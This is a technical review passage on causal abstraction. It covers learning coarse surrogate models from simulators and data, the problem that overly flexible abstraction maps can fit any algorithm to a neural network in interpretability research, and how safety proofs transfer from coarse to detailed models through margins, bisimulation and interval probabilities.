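### Learning from a simulator

So far the coarse model has been given, but it can also be trained. This is easiest when the detailed model is a program that can be run under any intervention. Policymakers use agent-based simulators, which follow each person or company separately. These are often slow, so a faster model, called a surrogate, can stand in for the simulator. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024), Dyer, Bishop and colleagues showed how to train surrogates that respond correctly to interventions.

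The main example is an epidemic on a grid. Each person is susceptible, infected or recovered, and can catch the disease from any of four neighbors. If each infected neighbor passes it on with probability 0.2, a susceptible person with two infected neighbors catches it with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Recovered people eventually become susceptible again. A lockdown sets the probability of infection to zero for five steps.

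The modeller supplies tau, which counts the people in each of the three states. The method learns the surrogate's equations and the intervention map, omega. Omega is needed because an infection rate among neighbors on a grid has a different meaning from an infection rate in equations for the whole population. Training minimizes

the average, over interventions i drawn from a chosen distribution, of KL(tau(P_L(i)), P_H(omega(i))).

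Minimizing this average is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the simulator's actual outputs under the surrogate, so it doesn't require calculating the simulator's probabilities.

Dyer and colleagues trained three kinds of surrogate on 1,000 simulator runs each. One used standard epidemic equations, one a neural network, and one combined the two. They trained one version of each kind only on runs without lockdowns and another on a mixture of runs with and without them. The table gives the median squared errors from five repeats, in the units they report.

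| Surrogate | Test runs | Trained on the mixture | Trained without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Mixture | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| Neural network | Mixture | 3.5 | 49.4 |
| Both | Mixture | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Equations | No lockdowns | 18.4 | 4.4 |
| Neural network | No lockdowns | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Both | No lockdowns | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Surrogates trained without lockdowns predicted the effects of lockdowns badly. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than none. But in five repeats, the neural network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" as the worst option, and once ranked it as the best. No surrogate trained on the mixture ranked it as the best.

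Dyer and colleagues say that training on the mixture slightly reduces accuracy when there is no lockdown. This is fair for the two surrogates with neural networks, but the error of the surrogate that uses only equations rose from 4.4 to 18.4. Omega is the only adjustable parameter in those equations, and apparently no single value worked well both with and without a lockdown.

The paper calls the two kinds of training "interventional" and "observational". Dyer, Bishop and colleagues concede in an earlier version, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), that these names are misleading, because both kinds set the disease's parameters by intervention. So the experiment shows that training has to include the kind of intervention people will later ask about, but not that training on interventions in general is enough.

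A low average error can hide a large error for one policy, as Dyer and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that the share of interventions with a KL divergence of at least ε is no more than C/ε, where C is the average cross-entropy and can be estimated from samples. But C also includes the simulator's own randomness, which makes it large: about 1,990 for their best surrogate on the mixed test runs. With that value, the bound guarantees only that no more than 5% of interventions have a divergence of about 40,000 or more, so it gives almost no information about individual policies here.

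The surrogates ran about three times as fast as the simulator. Since training a surrogate requires 1,000 simulator runs, using one saves time only after about 1,500 uses, even without counting the time spent fitting it to those runs. The savings should be greater for slower simulators.

Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2024), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, also learn from simulated interventions, but their interventions shift variables instead of setting them to fixed values. The user chooses one target variable, and the method looks for a few coarse causes that explain it. They tested the method on toy and mechanical systems. Dyer and colleagues argue that the method becomes impractical for large simulators, partly because it assumes linear equations.

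### Learning when only data exist

Researchers cannot rerun the climate or a patient's life under a randomly drawn intervention. When they have only observational records, as in the El Niño study, they must use assumptions in place of the missing experiments.

*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* assumes linear equations, a linear tau, no hidden common causes and no effects that cancel exactly. Under these assumptions, it proves Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive. It also proves that if one coarse variable affects another, every low-level variable that makes up the first must have a path to the second that avoids all other mapped variables. For example, if one power station's smoke reached no town, total emissions could not be a coarse cause of pollution in the towns, because changing that station's emissions would change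 the total without affecting the pollution.

The paper's learning method, Abs-LiNGAM, takes a large set of low-level measurements and a small set in which somebody has measured both levels at once. It has four steps:

- Estimate tau from the small joint dataset.
- Apply tau to the large dataset and learn the coarse model from the result.
- Use the coarse model to work out which low-level paths can't exist.
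- Learn the low-level model without considering those paths.

In the last step, the coarse model helps find the detailed one. If, in the coarse model, one group of 100 variables doesn't affect another group of 100, the search can skip the 10,000 possible arrows from the first to the second. In simulations, this made the search substantially faster than a standard method that uses only the low-level data.

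Learning which variable is the cause from such data requires noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose x and e are independent coin tosses, each 1 or −1, and y = x + e. If we treat y as the cause, the best linear prediction of x is y/2. The error is 0 when y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when y is 0. Since the error depends on y, we can tell that y is not the cause. If x and e followed bell curves instead, the error would be independent of y, and both directions would fit equally well.

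We can measure both levels only if someone has already defined every coarse variable. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane, 2026) relaxes this requirement. The user defines some coarse variables, such as a treatment and an outcome, and supplies the low-level causal graph and data. The method then looks for the missing coarse variables. It aims to leave no hidden common causes, just as adding wealth removed one in the cancer drug example, and to add no variable it doesn't need.

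Several solutions may exist. Suppose wealth affects diet and housing, and these affect both treatment and recovery. One could add a single variable that combines diet and housing, or add wealth, diet and housing separately. The combined variable makes wealth unnecessary, because wealth affects treatment and recovery only through diet and housing.

The causal graph allows both solutions, so the choice depends on the size of the effects. If a unit of diet adds 1 to treatment and 2 to recovery, and a unit of housing adds 2 and 4, the single variable "diet plus twice housing" captures both. If housing adds 2 and 3 instead, no single weighted sum works. Massidda and colleagues prove that at most one solution meets a condition on the coarse effects. The condition rules out keeping diet and housing separate when their effects are proportional. Their algorithm finds that solution if its regressions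 are exact. In simulations that met the condition, it also recovered the missing variables from limited data. However, the method needs a correct low-level graph, which many systems don't have.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) assumes that the low-level variables affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. With 1,000 neurons and 10 factors, this reduces the possible arrows from about a million between neurons to 20,000 between neurons and factors. The method learns a low-level causal model with this structure and uses the factors as the coarse variables, without requiring predefined coarse variables or a known graph.

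The paper proves that the resulting coarse model is a uniform transformation of the low-level one if the factors have no noise of their own. To recover the true factors, apart from trivial relabeling, it also assumes that for each factor, at least one low-level variable influences it and no other factor, and at least one is influenced by it and no other factor. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables these are. Unlike in a constructive abstraction, one neuron can contribute to several factors.

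The experiments include simulations with known factors and a neural network that does arithmetic, though the paper analyzes the network's factors only qualitatively. The theorem guarantees that the coarse model matches the low-level model the algorithm learned, which may differ from the real system. Researchers can check the coarse model against a neural network by intervening on the neurons and measuring the Causal Abstraction Error, but if they only have recordings from a brain, they would need new experiments.

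## Abstraction maps flexible enough to fit any model

Every comparison between a detailed model and a coarse one uses the map tau. If tau can be arbitrarily complicated, it can do the computation that the coarse model is supposed to describe, and almost any coarse model will count as a faithful abstraction.

Suppose someone claims that a filing cabinet multiplies. The cabinet has two drawers, each holding a card with a number on it. The coarse model has variables A, B and P, with P = A × B. Tau sets A and B to the numbers on the cards and P to their product. If the cards are 6 and 7, P is 42. Replacing the 7 with an 8 changes P to 48, as the coarse model predicts. The same holds for every way of changing the cards, so the coarse model is an exact transformation of the cabinet. But tau does all the multiplying, and a map that added the numbers would show equally well that the cabinet adds.

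Constructive abstraction requires P to have its own part of the cabinet, which excludes this map. But researchers studying neural networks often recode the low-level variables before dividing them into groups, and the recoding can bring the problem back.

Researchers can also study the problem best in neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that, with enough computing power, people can observe and change anything inside an artificial network, which nobody can do with a brain.

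### Swapping values between runs

To test whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. They then take the part of the source run's internal state that supposedly holds a certain variable, copy it into the base run, and let the base run continue. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two-digit addition, where the coarse algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one. The base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry and gives 91. The source is 18 + 11, which doesn't need one. If the network follows the algorithm, copying the carry variable from source to base should make it answer 81.

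Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the coarse algorithm predicts.

A network rarely stores a variable like the carry in a separate set of neurons, so distributed alignment search looks for such variables in combinations of neurons. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these coordinates and rotates back. With two neurons, for example, it could swap their sum and leave their difference unchanged. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this method to study how language models choose pronouns.

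The researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates to swap. Training then adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights fixed, so that the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The search thus uses the algorithm's predictions to choose the map. This is a minor worry if the available maps are so simple that most wrong algorithms would fail under all of them.

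### Any algorithm fits any network that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if the search may use any one-to-one recoding of a layer instead of a rotation. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it, for all swaps of values from actual runs. The theorem has five assumptions:

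- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs lead to different internal states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The stairwell light, which is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, shows how the proof works. Suppose a small machine controls the light by setting a dial based on the switches: 0 if both are down, 1 if only the second is up, 2 if only the first is up, and 3 if both are up. The light is on if the dial is at 1 or 2. A spare dial always reads 0 and affects nothing.

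Suppose someone proposes that the machine first checks whether both switches are up, then turns on the light if that check fails and at least one switch is up. To make this algorithm fit, we recode dial position d as the pair (d, d). The first number supposedly holds the result of the check, since it is 3 exactly when both switches are up. A swap takes the first number from the source and keeps the second from the base. If both switches are up in the source and only the first is up in the base, the swap gives (3, 2).

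This pair never arises when the machine runs normally, so we can choose which machine state it stands for. The algorithm predicts that the light will be off, so we choose a state with the dial at 0. We can do the same for each of the 12 mixed pairs, using different readings of the spare dial to keep the states distinct. The algorithm then predicts every swap correctly.

A rival algorithm, which copies the position of the first switch and then compares it with the second, also fits if we choose different states for some of the pairs. For example, if only the first switch is up in the base and both are down in the source, the original algorithm predicts that the light will be on and the rival predicts that it will be off. The recoding is a table of the desired answers, which would need 999,000 entries for 1,000 possible inputs.

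The second assumption matters because a machine that recorded only whether the switches matched would have the same internal state with both up as with both down, and no recoding could recover the difference. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely meet this assumption when their weights are random and their arithmetic has unlimited precision. They concede that some language models may not meet the third assumption.

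### Networks with random weights

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also searched for maps. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons receives four vectors and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. They tested an algorithm that first works out whether each pair matches. Accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps (rotations), but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, which were small reversible neural networks. The drop may therefore reflect the limits of linear maps rather than where the network keeps the two answers. The most flexible maps even scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

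They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and break off just as Kristi gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The coarse algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest of the four sizes tested learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't solve the task. But the score counts only runs with a swap, so the map can supply answers that the network couldn't produce by itself.

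In the task with four vectors, however, an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector scored only about 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues reduced the training data to 1,000 examples, a non-linear map fitted over 99% of them, so they think the map was too small to fit the full set.

Sutter and colleagues' most informative experiment used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to use the steps of the first formula and another to use those of the second. With linear maps, the right algorithm scored almost perfectly in the second layer of both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, this difference almost disappeared.

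The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of deciding how flexible an abstraction map should be. Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, but unrestricted maps may find variables that the network doesn't use. No established principle determines how much flexibility to allow.

### Simpler maps

The strictest reply is to require each coarse variable to have its own neurons, without recoding. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that such constructive maps specify where each coarse variable is, which exact agreement alone does not. But they can miss real structure. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, earlier researchers found no grouping of neurons in a trained network that matched the two-equalities algorithm, although a rotation was enough to reveal it.

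Rotations, or linear maps generally, fit much of what researchers have found in language models, and they also worked in the experiment with known algorithms. But some encodings are not linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that store a symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in a sequence as the vector's length. No rotation puts the two in separate coordinates. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, add that when there are more concepts than neurons, recovering the concepts can require a non-linear method even if they are stored as linear mixtures.

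*Parasite Features* uses a thought experiment to show that linear maps can also produce false matches. It starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and adds a neuron, g, that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. Nothing in the network reads g. Another quantity, n, makes the next verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative, and n = −1 for both "the man" and "the woman".

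We can use a linear map to recode these two numbers as g and n − 2g. If we then copy g from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, g rises from −1 to 1. The other coordinate, n − 2g, has to stay at 1, so n rises to 3 and the verb becomes plural. In this test, gender appears to control the verb, but only the recoding connects them.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. The language model Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Rotations fail to find a carry variable in it, but a slightly more flexible linear map appears to find one. That map had combined two perpendicular directions, one that separates problems that need a carry from those that don't and one that shifts the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average.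 The model's accuracy therefore seems to depend little on the supposed variable, though the researchers caution that networks can compensate for missing parts.

They also prove that rotations can produce such false matches under stricter conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits how far a map can stretch distances when comparing networks. Such a limit would exclude the recoding of g and n, but not rotations, because they preserve distances.

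One could instead allow non-linear maps but penalize complexity. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. For the largest Pythia model tested, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task, while one- and two-layer maps scored that well only later in training. Reporting scores for several levels of complexity shows this pattern but doesn't settle which level is right.

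### Maps that work on new inputs

A table of answers has no entries for inputs its author never considered, so one could require the map to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues had already tested on sentences not used for training, but the same names appeared in both sets. When they tested on entirely different names, non-linear maps failed on the network with random weights but still scored perfectly on the trained network, where linear maps scored reasonably well.

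Geiger, Harding and Icard base their response to the dilemma on this kind of generalization. In the theory of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, any one-to-one recoding of a model's variables already counts as an exact transformation, as long as the interventions are recoded to match. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network therefore implements every algorithm for its task. They relate this to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object performs almost any computation if we can map its states to computational states however we like.

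They hold that even a contrived map gives real control, since the swaps do change the output as predicted. But an algorithm explains a network's behavior well only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, an algorithm for judging whether a price lies between two limits should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira. This distinction is sensible, but it means we learn little from the claim that a network implements an algorithm unless we also know which inputs the map has been tried on.

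Testing on new inputs has limits too. The test with new sentences missed a problem that new names exposed, so the new inputs have to differ in the right way. A forum discussion, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, points out more generally that two models can behave identically on every input tested, while the abstraction fails for one of them as soon as we add another input. The false carry variable in Llama worked even on addition problems that the search hadn't used. Testing on new inputs can expose a map that memorizes answers, but it may miss one that exploits an irrelevant regularity.

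### Choosing the map before the test

The map for any coarse model must therefore be fixed and justified independently of the agreement it is meant to establish. A thermometer meets this standard because people can build one and check it against other thermometers without knowing what pressure the ideal gas law predicts. The map for Dyer and colleagues' epidemic model also meets it, since it just counts susceptible, infected and recovered people. The filing cabinet's map doesn't, because the only reason to multiply the cards is that P is a product in the coarse model.

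*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the coarse variables for language models from established rules of sound, word formation and syntax. This prevents researchers from inventing variables to suit their results. However, a flexible map could still make the wrong rule fit, and a network may not use the linguists' variables.

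If nobody knows the map in advance, researchers can learn it from one set of cases, freeze it and test it on others. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used this method to look for the carry in four-digit problems, using rotations on two versions of a language model. On new problems, the frozen maps produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of swaps. Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights to see how high it scores when there is no learned algorithm to find.

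A map fixed in advance may be the wrong one, so a failed test doesn't prove that the coarse model is wrong. The low scores for the carry, for example, could mean that the finer model doesn't use a carry variable, or that it stores one in a form that rotations can't isolate.

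## Which safety properties carry over to the finer model

Suppose the map between a coarse model and a finer one is fixed in advance, and a system is proved safe in the coarse model. Whether the system is also safe in the finer model depends on how the two models are related and on the kind of safety proved.

A robot loads boxes into a goods lift whose cable may snap if the load exceeds 500 kg. The low-level model has variables for the weight and position of every box. The high-level model has only the number of boxes, N, and the load, with the equation load = 50N. A high-level state is bad if the load is above 500 kg. The robot may load up to eight boxes, so the load in the high-level model never exceeds 400 kg.

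### The transfer argument

If the coarse model is a tau-abstraction, the two models agree in every context u and under every allowed intervention i:

tau(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(tau_U(u), omega(i))

The proof shows that the right-hand side is never a bad state, so the left-hand side isn't either. Therefore, no allowed low-level intervention can lead to a low-level state that tau maps to a bad high-level state. If tau also maps every dangerous low-level state to a bad high-level state, no allowed intervention can lead the low-level model to a dangerous state.

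This argument has four premises:

- The equation holds, so the two models agree.
- The robot's action is an allowed intervention.
- The models cover the context in which the robot acts.
- Tau maps every dangerous low-level state to a bad high-level state.

In each row of the table, one premise fails and the robot has loaded eight boxes. The coarse model predicts 400 kg every time.

| Premise that fails | What happens | Actual load |
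|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The boxes weigh 70 kg each | 560 kg |
| Allowed interventions | The robot, which weighs 150 kg, rides in the lift with the boxes | 550 kg |
| Contexts | Rain adds 15 kg to each box, but the models cover only dry days | 520 kg |
| Dangerous states | The robot stacks all the boxes on one side and the lift jams | 400 kg |

A coarse model of a lift can represent the total load correctly and still miss a jam, because tau, the map from low-level to high-level states, discards the boxes' positions. A balanced load and a lopsided one that jams the lift therefore have the same high-level state. If that state is marked unsafe because it includes the dangerous arrangement, the safety proof also fails for balanced loads. The alternative is to add a variable for balance to the coarse model. An equilibrium model of a pipe has the same defect, since its map keeps only the final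 pressure and discards any earlier spike that could burst the pipe.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, build the premise about dangerous states into their method. They divide a continuous space into finitely many regions. The region labelled unsafe must contain every unsafe point, but it may also contain safe ones.

Strong abstraction doesn't remove the premise about allowed interventions, because the equation still doesn't cover low-level interventions that have no translation.

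The argument doesn't require omega to preserve order or to be surjective. A high-level intervention that nobody can carry out may make the proof harder, but it can't make the conclusion false. Surjectivity matters when the coarse model predicts danger, because if every high-level intervention and context has a low-level counterpart, then some low-level intervention leads to a state that tau maps to a bad one.

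An exact transformation supports a similar argument about probabilities, because the probability of reaching a bad state in the coarse model equals the probability of reaching a state that tau maps to a bad one in the finer model. But a probability of zero doesn't rule out danger in contexts that themselves have probability zero, such as a gas grill without oxygen.

### Keeping a margin

Now suppose the boxes weigh between 45 and 55 kg, and the robot may load up to ten. The coarse model can be wrong by up to 5 kg per box, so its worst-case error, α, is 50 kg. For nine boxes it predicts 450 kg, so the true load is at most 500 kg and the cable holds. For ten boxes it predicts 500 kg, which isn't a bad state, but the true load could be 550 kg.

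In general, the proof must show that every coarse prediction is more than α away from every bad state. When the true state is mapped to the coarse model, it is within α of the prediction, so it can't be bad.

The average errors that Beckers and colleagues define limit how often large errors occur, though they don't provide such a margin. The probability of an error of at least m is no more than the average error divided by m. In the trapped-smoke example, the coarse model predicts pollution of 2, with an average error over contexts of 0.2. If the legal limit is 7, which is 5 above the prediction, the risk of reaching it is at most 0.2 / 5 = 4%, and the exact risk is 1%.

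Averaging over implementations as well gives an error of 0.011 and an apparent risk of at most 0.22%. These figures hold only while people use the two stations in the assumed proportions. If an AI system always chose the station in the valley, the risk would be 1%.

A coarse model needs no margin if its errors are always in the safe direction. If it counts every box as 50 kg and no box weighs more, it never understates the load, so its safety proofs hold no matter how much it overstates the load.

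### Very small risks

For risks, a useful measure of error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Reaching a bad state is one such event. So if the models' predictions differ by at most δ in total variation,

true risk ≤ proved risk + δ.

Suppose the proved risk is one in a million and δ is 0.01. The bound on the true risk is then 0.010001, or about 1%. Proving a risk of one in a billion instead would barely change the bound, because nearly all of it comes from the model's error. A one-in-a-million proof is useful only if the model's error is about as small, and confirming that by random testing would take millions of tests.

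The Jensen–Shannon distance also limits the error in a risk, because total variation is at most √2 times that distance. If the regulator always uses the station in the valley, the distance is about 0.06, so the error in the risk is at most about 0.08. The actual error is 0.01.

### Errors that build up over time

The coarse model can be wrong at many points in a plan with many steps. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, study systems that move at random from state to state. They call two states ε-bisimilar if they look the same to an observer and each can match the other's next move with a move to an ε-bisimilar state, except for a probability of at most ε.

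Bian and Abate prove that the probability of any observable event over k steps then differs between the two systems by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. They run the systems side by side and pair up their moves. The pairing fails with probability at most ε at each step, so it lasts for all k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. As long as it lasts, an observer sees the same thing in both systems.

| Steps | Bound if ε = 0.001 | Bound if ε = 0.00001 |
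|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a machine never fails in the coarse model, but in the detailed model it fails with probability 0.001 at each step. After 1,000 steps, the probability that it has failed is 63% in the detailed model and still zero in the coarse one.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the same formula to a world model, their term for a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, this lower bound is about 37%.

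Without a time limit, the difference in the probability of failure can be as large as 1, since the machine in the detailed model is certain to fail eventually. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) discuss a bound for cases without a time limit in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*. The bound applies only when the models agree exactly on which states can no longer lead to failure, so it doesn't cover the two models of the machine. When the models do agree, their probabilities of failure differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the system either fails or reaches a state from which it can't fail. For a task that takes 20 steps on average, an ε of 0.001 adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk.

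These bounds also depend on the definition of closeness. Suppose a machine's wear is a whole percentage from 0% to 100%, and its chance of failing at the next step equals its wear. Neighboring grades are close. A weaker definition, which Bian and Abate criticize, would link all 101 grades into one group through their neighbors and compare only the chance of moving into the group. By that definition, a factory that delivers new machines is close to one that delivers completely worn-out ones, even though two steps later, after delivery and one use, the new machine is certain to be working and the worn-out one to have failed.

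### Inclusion instead of equality

Causal abstraction requires the coarse model to predict the right high-level state. For a safety proof, it is enough that the right state is among those the coarse model allows. Let S_H(u_H, k) be the set of states that the coarse model allows in context u_H under intervention k. The requirement is then

tau(M_L(u, i)) ∈ S_H(tau_U(u), omega(i)).

If none of these sets contains a bad state, the transfer argument works as before. A coarse model that meets this requirement is an over-approximation.

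Suppose each box weighs between 40 and 60 kg, and the coarse model allows any load from 40N to 60N kg for N boxes. Eight boxes weigh between 320 and 480 kg, so they are safe. Nine boxes weigh between 360 and 540 kg, so we can't prove them safe from the coarse model, even if they actually weigh only 450 kg.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed this idea for computer programs in the 1970s and called it abstract interpretation. An analyzer can track the range of each variable instead of running the program on every input. If x is between 0 and 10, then 2x + 1 is between 1 and 21, so dividing by it is safe. But a simple analyzer calculates that x − x is between −10 and 10, because it doesn't record that both values are the same x. It would therefore warn that dividing by x − x + 5 might divide by zero, although the divisor is always 5.

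Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a sound abstraction requires inclusion, meaning that each coarse step must allow everything the detailed step can produce, once mapped to the coarse model. They want world models to over-approximate all relevant effects where feasible. For human behavior, they suggest allowing a set of possible behaviors and requiring the proof to hold for each.

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) lets an equation in a causal model give a set of possible values instead of one. In one example, a patient will die without treatment but may die or recover with it. A statement about the effect of an intervention is true if it holds in every solution of the equations after the intervention. Both "if we treat her, she will recover" and "if we treat her, she will die" are therefore false.

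One such model refines another if both have the same variables and causal graph, and each equation in the first allows only values that the matching equation in the second also allows. Every solution of the first model is then a solution of the second, so a proof that no solution of the second contains harm also holds for the first. Because the variables must match, the modeller must use tau to express a detailed model's behavior in the coarse variables before checking whether it refines a coarse model.

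### Matching every step

Computer scientists use simulation relations for systems that change over time. A simulation relation pairs detailed states with coarse states so that whenever the detailed system can move, the coarse one can make a matching move to a paired state. Every path in the detailed system, however long, therefore has a counterpart in the coarse one. In a bisimulation, the detailed system can also match every move of the coarse one.

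Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time along a corridor of 30 cells, and the coarse model divides the corridor into three rooms of ten cells. At each step, the coarse robot can stay in its room or move to the next one. The coarse model simulates the finer one, so if a locked door keeps the coarse robot out of room 3 forever, it keeps the real robot out too. Without the door, the coarse robot can get from room 1 to room 3 in two steps, but the real one needs at least 11.

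This difference matters if a planner uses the coarse model to choose actions. It might send the robot to an exit in room 3 that closes after five steps, because the coarse model wrongly predicts that the robot will get there in time. The coarse model can safely over-approximate what the environment might do, but not what the planner relies on being able to do. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) therefore distinguishes ordinary simulation relations, which researchers mainly use to verify systems, from alternating ones, which suit controller design. Alternating relations treat the controller's choices and the environment's responses separately.

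Exact matching is a strict requirement for quantities such as temperature. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) uses a looser one, approximate bisimulation, which Antoine Girard and George Pappas introduced in 2007. It allows the outputs of paired states to differ by up to ε, and each system must be able to match the other's moves while keeping the outputs within ε.

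Suppose a room's temperature above the outdoors halves every hour, and a heater then adds a chosen amount. The coarse model does the same calculation but rounds the result to a whole degree. If the two models' temperatures differ by at most 1 degree now, they will differ by at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 degree an hour later, so a margin of 1 degree is always enough. But if differences doubled every hour instead, an initial difference of half a degree, together with the hourly rounding errors, could grow to more than 1,000 degrees in ten hours.

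Inclusion doesn't preserve every safety property. Dalrymple and colleagues note that specifications may include hyperproperties, which compare several possible runs of a system. Secrecy, for example, requires that what an observer sees doesn't depend on the secret. Suppose a coarse model allows a program to display either 0 or 1, whatever the password is. A detailed program that displays the last binary digit of the password does nothing the coarse model forbids, but it leaks part of the secret.

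| Claim proved in the coarse model | If it is a tau-abstraction | If it is an over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| No allowed action leads to a bad state | Carries over | Carries over |
| Some allowed action leads to a bad state | Carries over | May be a false alarm |
| The robot can reach the exit in time | Carries over | May be false |
| What an observer sees doesn't depend on the secret | Carries over for the information that tau keeps | May be false |

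### Intervals of probability

A Markov decision process describes a system whose next state depends on its current state, the chosen action and chance. In an interval Markov decision process, each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain how to calculate a guarantee for such a model. They imagine an opponent, called nature, who picks probabilities from the intervals to make the outcome as bad as possible, and they choose the actions that do best against this opponent.

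When the detailed system is continuous, the intervals can account for the detail that the coarse model drops. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example that one can picture as a cart on a floor with six strips. The cart starts somewhere in strip 1, and one of five equally likely gusts of wind moves it. Gust 1 leaves the cart in strip 1 or 2, gust 2 leaves it in strip 2 or 3, and so on up to gust 5, which leaves it in strip 5 or 6. For each gust, which of the two strips the cart ends up in depends on exactly where in strip 1 it started, and the coarse model doesn't record that.

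The lower limit of a strip's interval is the total probability of the gusts that are certain to leave the cart there, and the upper limit is the total probability of the gusts that might. No gust is certain to leave the cart in any particular strip, so all the lower limits are 0. The upper limits are 1/5 for strips 1 and 6, and 2/5 for the others.

Suppose strips 1 to 3 are dangerous. The model's intervals allow them probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, which add up to 1, so the model guarantees only that the risk is at most 100%. But gusts 4 and 5 never leave the cart in those strips, so the true risk is at most 60%. The intervals are correct, but they don't rule out some impossible combinations of probabilities.

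Gracia and Lahijanian compare models that keep more of this information:

| What the coarse model records | Bound on the cart's risk |
|---|---|
| An interval for each strip | 100% |
| Also intervals for strips 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 combined | 80% |
| Also intervals for every pair of neighboring strips | 80% |
| The probability of each gust and the strips it can lead to | 60% |

The kind of model in the last row is provably never looser than the others if all of them divide the space and the disturbances in the same way. It can need more memory than separate intervals, but in the paper's experiments it balanced accuracy, memory and computing time well.

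Ignoring shared causes also makes intervals loose. Suppose two identical parts fail independently with the same unknown probability p, between 0.1 and 0.9, and an accident happens if the first part fails and the second doesn't. The risk is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If the parts could have different failure probabilities, the bound would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, reached when the first part fails with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Suilen and colleagues explain that many methods assume the probabilities can vary independently across states and actions, and that this assumption affects how hard the calculation is.

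*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (2026) proves, for one class of systems, that the coarse interval model's highest probability of reaching a state is at least the true highest probability, and its lowest is at most the true lowest. If the coarse model gives a maximum of 5% for reaching an unsafe state, the true probability is therefore at most 5%. These bounds can be loose, so a maximum of 50% doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

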